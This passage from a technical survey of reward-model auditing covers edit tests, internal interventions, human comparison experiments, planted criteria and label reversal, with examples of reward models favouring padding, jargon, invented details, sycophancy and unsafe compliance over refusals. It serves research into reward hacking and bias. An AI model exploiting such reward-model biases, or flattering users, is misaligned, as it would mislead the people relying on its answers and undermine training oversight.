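Wang and colleagues use edits to find criteria as well as to test them. They look for biases, which they define as properties that a reward model favours and people would dislike. They use Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences in place of people's. An LLM first reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes candidate properties. Another LLM then writes two versions of each response, one with the property and one without it. As in RATE, both versions are rewrites. A candidate is promising if the reward model gives the version with the property a higher average score and Claude prefers the version without it. An LLM then writes variations on the best candidates, and the process repeats.

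Revising candidates over several rounds can lead to criteria that few researchers would think of testing. On questions about politics, one candidate began as minor spelling or typographical errors, which lowered Skywork-V2-8B's score by 0.40 on average. Two rounds later it had become extra spacing between words, which raised the score by 0.91. The final version, triple spaces between words, raised the score by 0.41, although Claude preferred it in only 3% of pairs.

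To guard against chance findings, Wang and colleagues tested the remaining criteria on held-out prompts with a Bonferroni correction, then tested 17 of them again on another unseen set. Ten had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and Claude. The other seven may have been false positives, or their effects may have been real but too small to pass the final test's stricter threshold. The last two rounds used LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to make the edits, so the ten results are less likely to be due to quirks in one LLM's edits.

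A criterion can pass an edit test and still be worded wrongly. On questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a brief quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader criterion of their own, covering any specific false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, while Claude preferred the false version only 16% of the time. The quotation was probably one case of a more general preference for invented detail. Edit tests can reveal this only if researchers also try broader and narrower versions of the criterion.

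To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues artificially raised or lowered a reward model's scores based on three known properties, such as section headings. The LLM was most likely to propose the right property when many of the sampled responses had it and many did not. The search found biases in only 7 of its 20 topics, but the other 13 may also have biases, because a property that never appeared in the samples would have been hard to discover. Repeated variation may help with rare properties, as it did with triple spaces.

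### Changing a feature inside the reward model

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change how the reward model represents it. Many reward models convert a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, and calculate the score as a weighted sum, w · h. If a direction c in these numbers tracks a criterion, researchers can remove it:

h′ = h − (h · c)c

Here c has length 1, and h · c measures how strongly the response shows the criterion. Removing the direction lowers the score by (h · c) × (w · c). For example, if h · c is 2 and w · c is 0.3, the score falls by 0.6. That would reverse a lead of 0.4 if h · c were zero for the other response.

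Fein and colleagues classify reward models' failures by whether this kind of linear intervention can reduce them. They report that their intervention reduces the biases it targets without making the scores worse overall, and needs little labelled data. The method in *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the weights w, along directions for predefined attributes. For each new dataset, it selects which attributes to correct and by how much. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five stylistic biases, including length, measured in characters, and the number of paragraphs, estimated by counting line breaks. Simple counts like these make it easier to check whether a direction tracks the intended property.

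Sparse autoencoders can suggest directions that nobody has named in advance, but they miss some. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) acknowledge that their search missed some features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues had less success finding undesirable features this way than with their plain-language search. Failing to find a feature for a criterion is therefore weak evidence that the reward model ignores that criterion.

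An internal change can affect more than one criterion, even though it can't introduce typos or padding. If responses with lists are usually longer, a direction that tracks lists may also track length, and removing it will remove some of both. If removing the direction doesn't change the score, the model may represent the criterion in other directions too.

Text edits can help test whether a direction captures how the model represents a criterion, such as the use of lists. Suppose adding a list raises a response's score by 1 point, but the gap between the two versions shrinks to 0.1 when researchers remove the list direction from the model's representations of both. The direction then accounts for most of the edit's effect. If the gap stays at 1 point, either the edit changed something besides the list or the direction doesn't capture how the model represents lists.

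## Testing whether the same edits move human judges

An edit that adds jargon may raise a reward model's score even if the annotators who labeled its training data never wanted jargon. The model may have learned a cue that merely accompanied what they valued, as length can accompany completeness. For example, in one task from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a spoon had to reach a mouth, but the learned reward often depended on which side of the mouth the spoon was on as well as its distance.

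To find out whether the same edits change people's judgments, researchers have to show people the edited responses, because verdicts on the original pairs don't settle the question. When *RewardExplainer* looks for biases, it keeps a criterion only if it passes both edit tests and the reward model disagreed with the human preference on that pair. But people judged the whole responses, so they may have rejected one for a factual error and still liked the property that raised its score.

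### Designing the comparison

Each judge reads a prompt and two versions of one response that differ in a single criterion, then picks the better version or calls a tie. The judges don't have to explain their choices, so the result doesn't depend on how well they know their own reasons.

Judges shouldn't know which version has the added property. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people chose between research abstracts written by a person, edited by an LLM or generated by an LLM. Of those who knew the authorship, 55% chose the edited abstract, while those who had to guess it chose the three kinds about equally often.

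The original and edited versions should appear in random order. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, and the first proposal won 55.8% of 128,151 comparisons. Many real preferences are no stronger than this tendency to choose the first option. If the edited version always came second, the tendency alone would make judges seem to dislike the edit.

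Allowing ties keeps indifferent judges from choosing at random, but it makes the win rate ambiguous. Suppose the longer version wins 45 comparisons, the shorter one wins 35, and 20 are ties. The longer version's win rate is 45% of all comparisons, 56% without the ties, or 55% if each tie counts as half a win. Researchers should publish all three counts.

As in tests of reward models, some pairs should differ only by an irrelevant edit, such as a sentence reworded without changing its meaning. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer LLM-improved scientific texts to the human originals, especially for clarity and excitement. A version lengthened by an LLM could therefore win because the LLM also improved the wording. If reworded versions win 54% of the time and longer ones 55%, there is little sign that length matters.

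Researchers also need to choose the pairs before they know how people react to them. In 196 of 290 choices (67.6%) in *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people preferred responses that took account of what a user had implied. But the researchers picked the pairs after an earlier experiment, and according to the paper, the figure doesn't estimate the preference across all its prompts.

### How many comparisons are enough

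The number of comparisons depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p at the 5% level, researchers need about:

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 0.5 in the numerator is the standard deviation of a single choice when people have no preference, and √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation when the true win rate is p. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection (the test's power) at 80%. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is about 1.95 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 780. For a win rate of 60%, n is about 195.

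These figures exclude ties. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, getting 780 usable ones requires 975 in total. Testing the criterion against an irrelevant edit takes more comparisons, because both win rates are uncertain. Distinguishing 55% from 50% requires about 1,560 comparisons of each kind.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten judgements from someone who loves lists reveal one person's taste ten times. If each person makes m judgements, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the effective number is:

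effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 78 people making ten judgements each and a ρ of 0.1, the 780 judgements give about as much information as 410 independent ones. Different people's judgements of the same pair are also correlated, because any oddity in the edit affects them all. Working conditions could add to this correlation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that longer exposure to the content they rate makes raters favour unconditionally validating responses. If so, recruiting more raters under the same conditions wouldn't average out the shift.

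Failing to find an effect is not evidence that there is none, particularly in a small experiment. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), which tests how LLMs choose hotels, concludes that an attribute has no effect only if two one-sided tests rule out effects of 1.5 percentage points or more in either direction. Using this method to show that a win rate is within 5 percentage points of 50% would take about 860 comparisons for 80% power, even if the true rate were exactly 50%.

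### Five properties in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with reward models on five properties: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy". For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research. They made 100 pairs per property with RATE's double rewriting.

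For every property except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each pair got three judgements and nobody could judge more than three pairs, so repeated judgements are a minor problem. Judges could call a tie and had to justify their choice. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They knew the purpose of the experiment and could probably recognise the vague versions, so the vagueness result is less trustworthy.

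The table shows how often the version with more of the property won. The last column is calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Property | Pairs counted | Judges' majority chose it | Reward models chose it | Pairs with unanimous judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 33.7% | 60.1% | 14 |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% | 47.5% | 29 |
| Structure | 95 | about 90% | 89.5% | 40 |
| Sycophancy | 85 | about 50% | slightly less often than judges | 19 |
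| Vagueness | 98 | much less often than models | about 61% | 56 |

The percentages appear to leave out ties and pairs on which the three human judges gave three different answers. The 33.7% for length matches 30 of the 89 remaining pairs, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 44%. People therefore tended to reject the added length that reward models tended to favour. They liked structure about as much as the models did, but the instructions had asked them to pay close attention to formatting. The sycophancy result has a margin of error of almost 11 points, so people could have a moderate preference in either direction. The three LLM judges in the study chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time.

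The results for jargon show why this experiment is needed. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A method could therefore correctly report that jargon weakly predicts those labels. But when jargon was the intended difference, new judges rejected it in about four pairs out of five. In the training data, jargon may have accompanied something the annotators wanted, such as technical detail. Lists, by contrast, won 65.5% of the time in the training data and about 90% in the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a property may make it more noticeable, which could inflate the second figure.

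They also correlated the difference in each property with the choices on the edited pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. If the data recorded only which version had more of the property, that version would have won 68% and 44% of the time, respectively. People liked lists but disliked jargon and padding, so their average describes none of the five properties well.

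The reward models' choices differed from the judges' majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. This "miscalibration" ranged from 12.6% for structure to over 50% for jargon and vagueness. If a model and the majority chose independently at the rates in the table, they would disagree on 49% of jargon pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209), so the models were no better than chance at predicting when people would accept jargon. For structure, chance disagreement would be about 19%, so the models did somewhat better than chance.

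The judges' majority is an unreliable standard for length. All three judges agreed on only 14 of 89 pairs, fewer than the 22 or so expected if each had flipped a coin. Three other judges might have produced different majorities on many pairs, so some of the models' apparent errors on individual pairs may not be real errors. The overall dislike of added length is better supported than the majority's choice on any one pair. Majority voting also exaggerates the size of a preference. If each judge independently picks the shorter version 61% of the time, the majority of three picks it 66% of the time.

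Off-target changes may affect these results too. In the paper's sample edit for length, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training". Judges who rejected longer versions like this one may have done so because of the jargon rather than the length. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the structure result harder to reproduce.

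### Do people prefer assertive answers?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had earlier varied the tone of responses with four hidden instructions, which told models to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. The experiment covered 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations. One group of people rated quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Using separate groups prevented people's ratings of tone from influencing their own ratings of quality.

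The cautious instruction produced the lowest quality ratings, and the assertive one raised them slightly. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and found that people missed more factual errors in assertive responses. People marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Tone therefore seems to have affected how accurate people thought the responses were, as well as how much they liked them.

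But the instructions changed more than tone. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, but the remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model given this instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin. A judge could mark that down without caring about its tone. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68 and ratings of complexity at 0.53, but people may see an answer as more assertive because it is good. Assertiveness and complexity were also hard to separate, because people tended to rate simple answers as less assertive.

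Later experiments made smaller changes. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. Nine people then used a reference answer to mark each answer right or wrong. Their accuracy was 87.3% both with no added phrase and with confident phrases, and 87.0% with uncertain ones. The phrases affected LLM judges much more. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the stronger model's answers gained uncertain phrases. A preference for confidence could therefore be real in a dataset labelled by an LLM but absent from one labelled by people with reference answers.

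Without a reference answer, people seem to respond to hedging, although the wording matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that first-person hedges lowered users' confidence in a model's answer but made users' own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on users' confidence. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a partner in a puzzle task had placed a piece correctly. Hedged messages made people rate moves as less likely to be correct, but also helped them tell right moves from wrong ones. The gap between ratings of right and wrong moves was 27.7 points with hedged messages and about zero with generic ones. People may therefore mark down a hedged answer because they take the hedge as information about accuracy, in which case "prefers a confident tone" would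 misdescribe what they want.

### Varying several criteria at once

Testing one criterion at a time can't show how criteria work together, which matters because they often occur together in real responses. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes in a French chatbot arena and found that many of the associations with formatting, length and language overlapped. A factorial design varies several properties independently. With two levels each of length, list formatting and confidence, researchers would write eight versions of each response. In a conjoint experiment, a method survey researchers often use, people choose between options with randomly assigned properties.

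The usual result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits to Hainmueller and colleagues (2014). For lists, it is:

AMCE = average of [P(chosen with a list) − P(chosen without a list)]

The AMCE averages the effect of changing one property, with the response's other properties held fixed, over the possible combinations of those other properties. It therefore depends on how common each combination is. If adding a list raises a long response's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and has no effect on a short one's, the AMCE is 10 points when half the versions are long and 18 points when 90% are. To describe real responses, researchers should match the dataset's proportions and report the effects for long and short responses separately.

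This design needs fewer comparisons than separate experiments because each comparison can provide evidence about several criteria. If every judge sees two of the eight versions at random, the two differ on any given criterion half the time. About 1,560 comparisons would then include 780 for each of the three criteria, while separate experiments would need 2,340 in total. Detecting interactions, such as lists helping only long responses, usually takes more data than detecting the average effects.

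Conjoint experiments and single edits can even give opposite results. Suppose 40% of judges always choose the version with a list, and the other 60% mildly dislike lists. When a list is the only difference, it wins 40% of the time, because even a mild dislike decides the choice. When other properties vary at random, suppose the dislike decides only a quarter of the second group's choices and the rest split evenly. That group then chooses the version with a list 37.5% of the time, so lists win 62.5% of the time overall (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.375). The single edit shows which version more people prefer, while the conjoint experiment also reflects how much they care. The conjoint figure is more relevant to ordinary preference pairs, in which responses differ in many ways.

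In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used a factorial design to vary the detail (low or high) and confidence (low, medium or high) of AI answers. Each of the 304 participants saw all six combinations, and rated a claim before and after reading an answer. Detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also shifted beliefs, but reversed people's positions less often. Because the study measured belief rather than preference, its results can't validate a criterion inferred from preference data. The same design would work for that purpose if participants compared two of the answers instead.

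Text is harder to vary than the short tables of attributes in most conjoint surveys. Some combinations of properties hardly exist, such as a very short answer with many supporting facts. An LLM that makes three changes to a response also has more chances to alter something else than one that makes a single change. Judges should check that a sample of each of the eight versions has the intended properties before the experiment starts.

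### Limits of judging edited responses

Edited text can sound unnatural. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a sycophantic edit includes the phrase "truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". They acknowledge that their edits may not reflect the full range of natural phrasing. A judge who rejects that example may still like a response that agrees with them more tactfully. Researchers can test mild and strong versions of each edit, and ask separate judges to rate how natural each version sounds.

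An average can hide opposite preferences, as with the original labels. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) defines an attribute's effect for each individual, and the AMCE averages these effects over people. If half the judges choose lists 80% of the time and the other half 20%, lists win 50% overall. Finding this split requires many judgements from each person, even though repeated judgements make the overall average less precise. If each person judged 20 pairs, nearly everyone with no preference would choose lists between 6 and 14 times, while the two groups in this example would cluster around 16 and 4.

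The new judges may also differ from the original annotators in taste, expertise or care. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Showing the new judges a few pairs twice would reveal how consistent they are. The situation also matters, because Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own questions, while judges of edited pairs usually read answers to someone else's.

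That difference could explain why sycophancy won only about half the time in the edited pairs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, in both hypothetical and live chats. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Someone reading another person's conversation has no reason to feel understood. However, these experiments varied the AI's whole manner, so they isolate the effect of agreement less cleanly than an edit does.

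LLM annotators can themselves judge the edited responses, as they did in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). Researchers recovered the rules by which GPT and Qwen models labelled responses as unsafe, then had GPT-4o edit responses so that the rules predicted a different label. Many of the models' labels changed from unsafe to safe, and the rules correctly predicted the new labels for most edited responses.

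With human annotators, the closest equivalent is to include the edits when collecting the preference data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for this kind of targeted intervention instead of passive data collection. If 5% of a 20,000-pair dataset were edited pairs, the same annotators would make 1,000 controlled comparisons under the same instructions as for the other pairs.

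## Planting and removing criteria in the training data

Even an experiment with the original annotators can't reveal every reason behind their choices, so researchers have no complete list of the true criteria to check a method's results against. They can create one by labelling the data themselves. If they label a set of pairs so that the response with a numbered list always wins, a good method should report "uses a numbered list" and little else. Researchers can also take a criterion that a method found in real data, change the labels that support it, and train a new reward model to see whether it behaves differently.

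### Planting a criterion

A useful planted dataset contains decoys as well as the planted criterion. Suppose researchers build 1,000 pairs of responses and, in each pair, independently choose which response gets a list, which gets emojis and which gets a polite opening. Only the list decides the label, so a method that reports emojis as a criterion is clearly wrong. Researchers can then run the later tests on every reported criterion. If a test often accepts emojis or rejects lists, they shouldn't trust it on real data.

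Researchers can also make the test harder by choosing pairs in which the response with the list is usually longer. Length will then predict the labels, but the researchers know it played no part in producing them because they wrote the rule. Reber and colleagues similarly tested RATE on effects they knew to be about zero.

Findeis and colleagues tested ICAI on three datasets with planted principles. Each had 30 pairs, ten for each of three principles. The first dataset favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream, choices on which neither people nor LLMs should have a preference. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, which LLMs already favour, and the third reversed the second's labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the pairs with and without the lists of principles ICAI recovered. The lists clearly improved its agreement with the labels on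 the first and third datasets. On the second, agreement was high with or without the lists, but it varied more between runs with them.

The dataset about cats and ice cream provides the best evidence. On the reversed labels, a list could help just by making the LLM choose the response it considers worse, as with the flipped AlpacaEval labels. A list can't help this way if the LLM has no opinion about lemon and raspberry. If the LLM applies correct principles perfectly and guesses on the other pairs, one correct principle would give about 67% agreement (10 pairs plus half of the other 20), two would give 83%, and all three would give 100%.

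But agreement wouldn't reveal false principles. A list that also included "prefer tea over coffee" could still score 100%, because that principle would never apply. Findeis and colleagues note that the lists often corresponded closely to the planted principles, but they judged this by reading the lists, without counting hits and errors.

Agreement fell on all three of the same datasets, as it did on AlpacaEval, when Findeis and colleagues skipped ICAI's step of testing the principles against the labels.

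### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a method recovers planted criteria:

precision = correct criteria reported / all criteria reported

recall = planted criteria found / all criteria planted

If researchers plant 10 criteria and a method reports 12, of which 8 are correct, its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. If the method instead reported 30 criteria and found 9 of the planted ones, recall would rise to 90% but precision would fall to 30%. A developer looking for harmful preferences may accept the lower precision, because a person can investigate the false alarms. Someone about to publish a claim about a demographic group should care more about precision.

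If two of the eight correct phrases describe the same planted criterion, such as "uses lists" and "organises points as bullets", the method has found only seven of the ten planted criteria, and recall is 70%. A reported phrase can count as correct if readers who apply it nearly always give the same marks, including the same direction, as they would with the planted wording.

Ten planted criteria are too few to estimate recall precisely. If a method finds 8 of 10, the 95% interval for recall is roughly 49% to 94%, even if it finds each criterion independently. Researchers can narrow the interval by planting different criteria in many datasets.

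### PREDICT's check across several examples

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users with known preferences to test a method that infers preferences from actions. In one setting, each user collects objects on a five-by-five grid, liking one shape and one colour and disliking another shape and colour. In the other, GPT-4o plays users with fixed tastes in summaries and emails.

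For the grid, the researchers scored the inferred preferences by intersection over union, which divides the number of preferences in both the true and inferred sets by the number in either. In the example above, this would be 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 57%. The score penalises both false and missing preferences but doesn't distinguish between them.

The PREDICT method also tries to remove false preferences before using them. It first splits combined preferences into parts, so that one wrong part doesn't cause it to discard a correct one. An LLM then compares each part with several examples of what the user did and scores each comparison from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). The method drops a preference if its average score is below 0.25, but only after checking at least two examples, or three on the grid. It can therefore keep a preference that one example contradicts, since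 scores of +2, 0 and −1 average 0.33, but it drops a preference that the examples neither support nor contradict.

This should catch guesses that fit only one example, but it may not catch vague ones, because an LLM could decide that almost any competent email confirms "writes clearly". Scoring the same phrase against other users' emails would help, since a preference that fits everyone equally well reveals little about one person. With preference pairs, researchers could score the rejected responses too.

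Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also used known preferences to check a scoring method. They gave writing agents every subset of a user's true preferences and measured how well each agent did. Agents given more of the true preferences should do better. In an earlier benchmark, though, the correlation between preference accuracy and how much the user had to edit was below 0.5, partly because two texts written from identical preferences can need very different amounts of editing.

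Researchers could run this check on ICAI's planted data by giving an LLM judge each of the eight subsets of the three principles, including the empty one. If the judge's agreement with the labels didn't rise as researchers added correct principles to its list, agreement would be a poor measure of whether a list is right.

### Planting a bias in increasing doses

Researchers can plant a criterion that decides only some of the labels. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, added gender bias to hiring preferences in steps. They described 200 people, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Each of the 400 descriptions had two responses, one recommending a job in which at least 90% of workers are women and the other a job in which at most 10% are. An LLM first chose between the responses according to Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic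 publishes for its chatbot.

The researchers then took each choice that went against the gender stereotype and reversed it with probability q, which they set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If 55% of the original choices matched the stereotype, the expected share after the reversals is 0.55 + 0.45q, which is 64% when q is 0.2 and 100% when q is 1. Any pair reversed at one value of q stayed reversed at every higher value, so differences between the resulting datasets come from the added bias, not from a new random selection of pairs.

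Gaebler and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on these labels and used each to select responses for training a chatbot. With ordinary neural reward models, the chatbot's recommendations became substantially more stereotyped as the dose increased, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which the hiring data didn't cover. The other kind of reward model computes a weighted sum of marks on 89 written criteria. With this kind, the chatbot's recommendations changed little. One criterion measures whether the chatbot treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

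The comparison wasn't completely even. The neural models trained on all 400 hiring pairs, while the criteria-based models used 200 of them along with unaltered rankings from three other tasks. Some of the difference may therefore come from the other tasks diluting the hiring data.

This experiment tested whether a planted bias reaches the chatbot, not whether a method can recover it. The stability of the criteria-based models would be a weakness in a recovery method, because a method limited to a fixed list of criteria can't report a bias those criteria don't cover. But the graded design would work well for testing recovery. For example, a method that tests 400 candidate criteria on 400 independent pairs with a Bonferroni correction needs a win rate of about 60% to detect one. It would probably miss the 55% lean in the original labels and find the 64% lean at the first dose.

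### Why planted criteria may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant criteria they can name in a few words, and an LLM is likely to propose the same words. A natural preference may have no short name, or may depend on the prompt. Planted criteria can also be unusually common and consistent. In ICAI's datasets, each principle accounted for a third of the pairs. Real annotators disagree with each other, weigh several properties at once, and may care about something that distinguishes only 2% of pairs.

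A more realistic test would plant a weak preference in real data. Suppose that in 500 of 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, only one response ends with a question, and that response wins half the time. Reversing 50 of its 250 losses raises its win rate to 60% while changing only 0.5% of the dataset's labels. With 400 candidates, the corrected threshold for 500 pairs is about 59%, so the criterion would just pass. If the LLM misidentified which response ended with a question in a tenth of those pairs, the measured win rate would be about 58%, and the method would miss the criterion.

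The person running the recovery method shouldn't know what the researchers planted, or whether they planted anything. Even then, good results on planted data are best treated as an upper limit on how well the method finds natural criteria. A method that can't find a planted criterion will probably struggle with natural ones of similar strength, but finding a planted criterion doesn't guarantee that it will find natural ones.

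### Reversing the labels that support a criterion

Researchers can test whether a criterion in real preference labels shaped a reward model by changing those labels and retraining. Movva and colleagues did this with WIMHF's strongest finding on Chatbot Arena, that users tend to vote against refusals. They looked for pairs in which one response refused a request and the other often complied with something unsafe. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B.

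The model trained on the original labels answered only 8.9% of the safety questions correctly in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Guessing gives 25%, so the model had learned to score unsafe answers above safe ones. After the reversal, its accuracy was 46.2%. Accuracy on other skills, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

Reversing 1,000 randomly chosen pairs probably wouldn't have had the same effect. Random reversals mostly add noise, which might move a model from 8.9% towards 25% but shouldn't take it well above 25%. Noise should also damage other skills, if it has any effect. A random control is still worth running because it would show how much the score varies between training runs.

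A more serious possibility is that reversing other safety-related pairs would work just as well. This could be tested by reversing 1,000 pairs without refusals in which users rejected the response that avoided sexual content. If safety improved just as much, "dislikes refusals" would be too narrow a description of what the model had learned, and "prefers unsafe content" might be better. The main results include neither control, so they show that the labels on the pairs that were reversed can change the model's safety, but not that refusals in particular were responsible.

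Reversing labels also adds evidence for the opposite criterion. If refusals lose 850 of the 1,000 pairs, deleting the pairs removes the evidence against refusals, while reversing them creates 850 examples in which refusing wins. A model could improve by learning from those new examples even if the original labels had hardly affected it. Deleting the pairs, or reversing only 350 of the losses so that refusals win half the time, would better test what the model learned from the original labels. Researchers should also test the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that now favours every refusal could do well on safety questions and still be a worse guide for a chatbot.

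Movva and colleagues used the same reversal to recalculate Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, without training a model. The Elo scores of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112. The preference against refusals therefore affects which chatbots appear best, regardless of what a reward model learns from it.

### Retraining on counterexamples

*RewardExplainer* gives an already trained reward model new pairs that contradict a criterion, leaving the original labels unchanged. For RM-Mistral-7B, the search found six suspicious criteria, including padding, polished wording and added statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o then inserted such properties into rejected responses. For example, a pair with a good short answer and a bad short one might become a pair with the same good answer and a padded version of the bad one. A second GPT-4o call kept only pairs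 in which the preferred response was still better and didn't have the property.

This produced 811 pairs for the reward model FsfairX. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these pairs mixed with 811 ordinary pairs, and a second copy on 1,622 ordinary pairs as a control. The table shows the percentage scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead a reward model.

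| Reward model | Before | General data | Targeted data | Targeted minus general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 3.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 2.5 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

Ordinary data produced 4.6 points of the 7.6-point improvement in FsfairX, about 60%. Without the control, a researcher would credit the targeted pairs with the whole improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, the targeted data did more, beating ordinary data by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. Skywork hardly changed on either test, and its 0.4-point difference could easily be noise, since the scores have no margins of error.

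The results by category don't fit the targeted criteria very well. On RewardHackBench's style questions, where less reliance on polished wording should help, general data did slightly better than targeted data for both FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. The control also doesn't account for the rewriting itself. GPT-4o edited the rejected response in every targeted pair, so the reward model could have learned to penalize signs of that editing. A second control could have GPT-4o add an irrelevant property to the rejected responses instead.

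### Combining retraining with edits

Editing a response shows what a finished reward model favours, but not whether the model learned that preference from the dataset under study. Retraining the model can help show whether it did, particularly when researchers test each version on the same edits.

Suppose adding a list raises the score by 0.8 points in a model trained on the original labels. Researchers change the labels on 1,000 pairs so that they no longer favour lists, and the effect falls to 0.3 points in the retrained model. In a control model trained with 1,000 random pairs altered, the effect is 0.7 points. The labels on the list pairs therefore account for about 0.4 points, the difference between the two retrained models. The remaining 0.3 points have another source, possibly weaker examples that the researchers left unchanged. A benchmark score can't isolate the effect of lists because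 it combines many criteria. For a fair comparison, the models should start from the same weights, use the same training settings and have scores on a comparable scale.

Retraining can also show whether a criterion affects a chatbot's behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues fitted their criteria-based reward to Gemma's choices, which were supposed to follow a constitution that discourages sycophancy. The fitted reward nevertheless gave sycophancy a positive weight. They then penalised sycophancy, selected new training responses and retrained the chatbots. All three chatbots they tested became less likely to rate a text higher just because the user liked it. This also happened with written arguments, although the training examples included only poems and maths solutions.

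The main burden is the number of training runs. Testing ten criteria, each with a targeted change and a matched control, takes 20 runs. Repeating each with three random seeds makes 60, and three runs on the original labels bring the total to 63. At two hours per run, that is 126 hours on one graphics processor. Rewriting 1,000 responses twice for each of the ten criteria would cost about $24 at RATE's prices. Small models and methods that train only a few added weights keep the computing requirements manageable. All of *RewardExplainer*'s experiments can run on a single A100 processor with 40 GB of memory, and Gaebler and colleagues released 445 sets of added weights from their experiments.

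Researchers also need the training data and a model they can retrain, which outsiders testing a company's reward model rarely have. Outsiders can train a small substitute on public data, but it may learn different criteria from the same labels. Since edit tests don't require retraining, it makes sense to run them first and save retraining for criteria that would change what a developer does with the data.

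## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

Tests of the same criterion can give different results and all be correct, because some concern the labels, some the reward model, and some the people who judged. The results are therefore more informative together than any one is alone. The audit below and all its numbers are invented, and each of its five criteria shows a different combination of results.

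### An invented audit

Suppose researchers have 20,000 preference pairs. They use 10,000 to propose criteria and 6,000 to select among them, and keep 4,000 for the final scoring. They also train a reward model on the first 16,000. From 60 candidate criteria, they choose five to audit. Three predicted the labels during selection, and the other two, accuracy and politeness, are properties that annotators often mention. Several readers have applied all five to a sample of pairs and largely agreed with one another.

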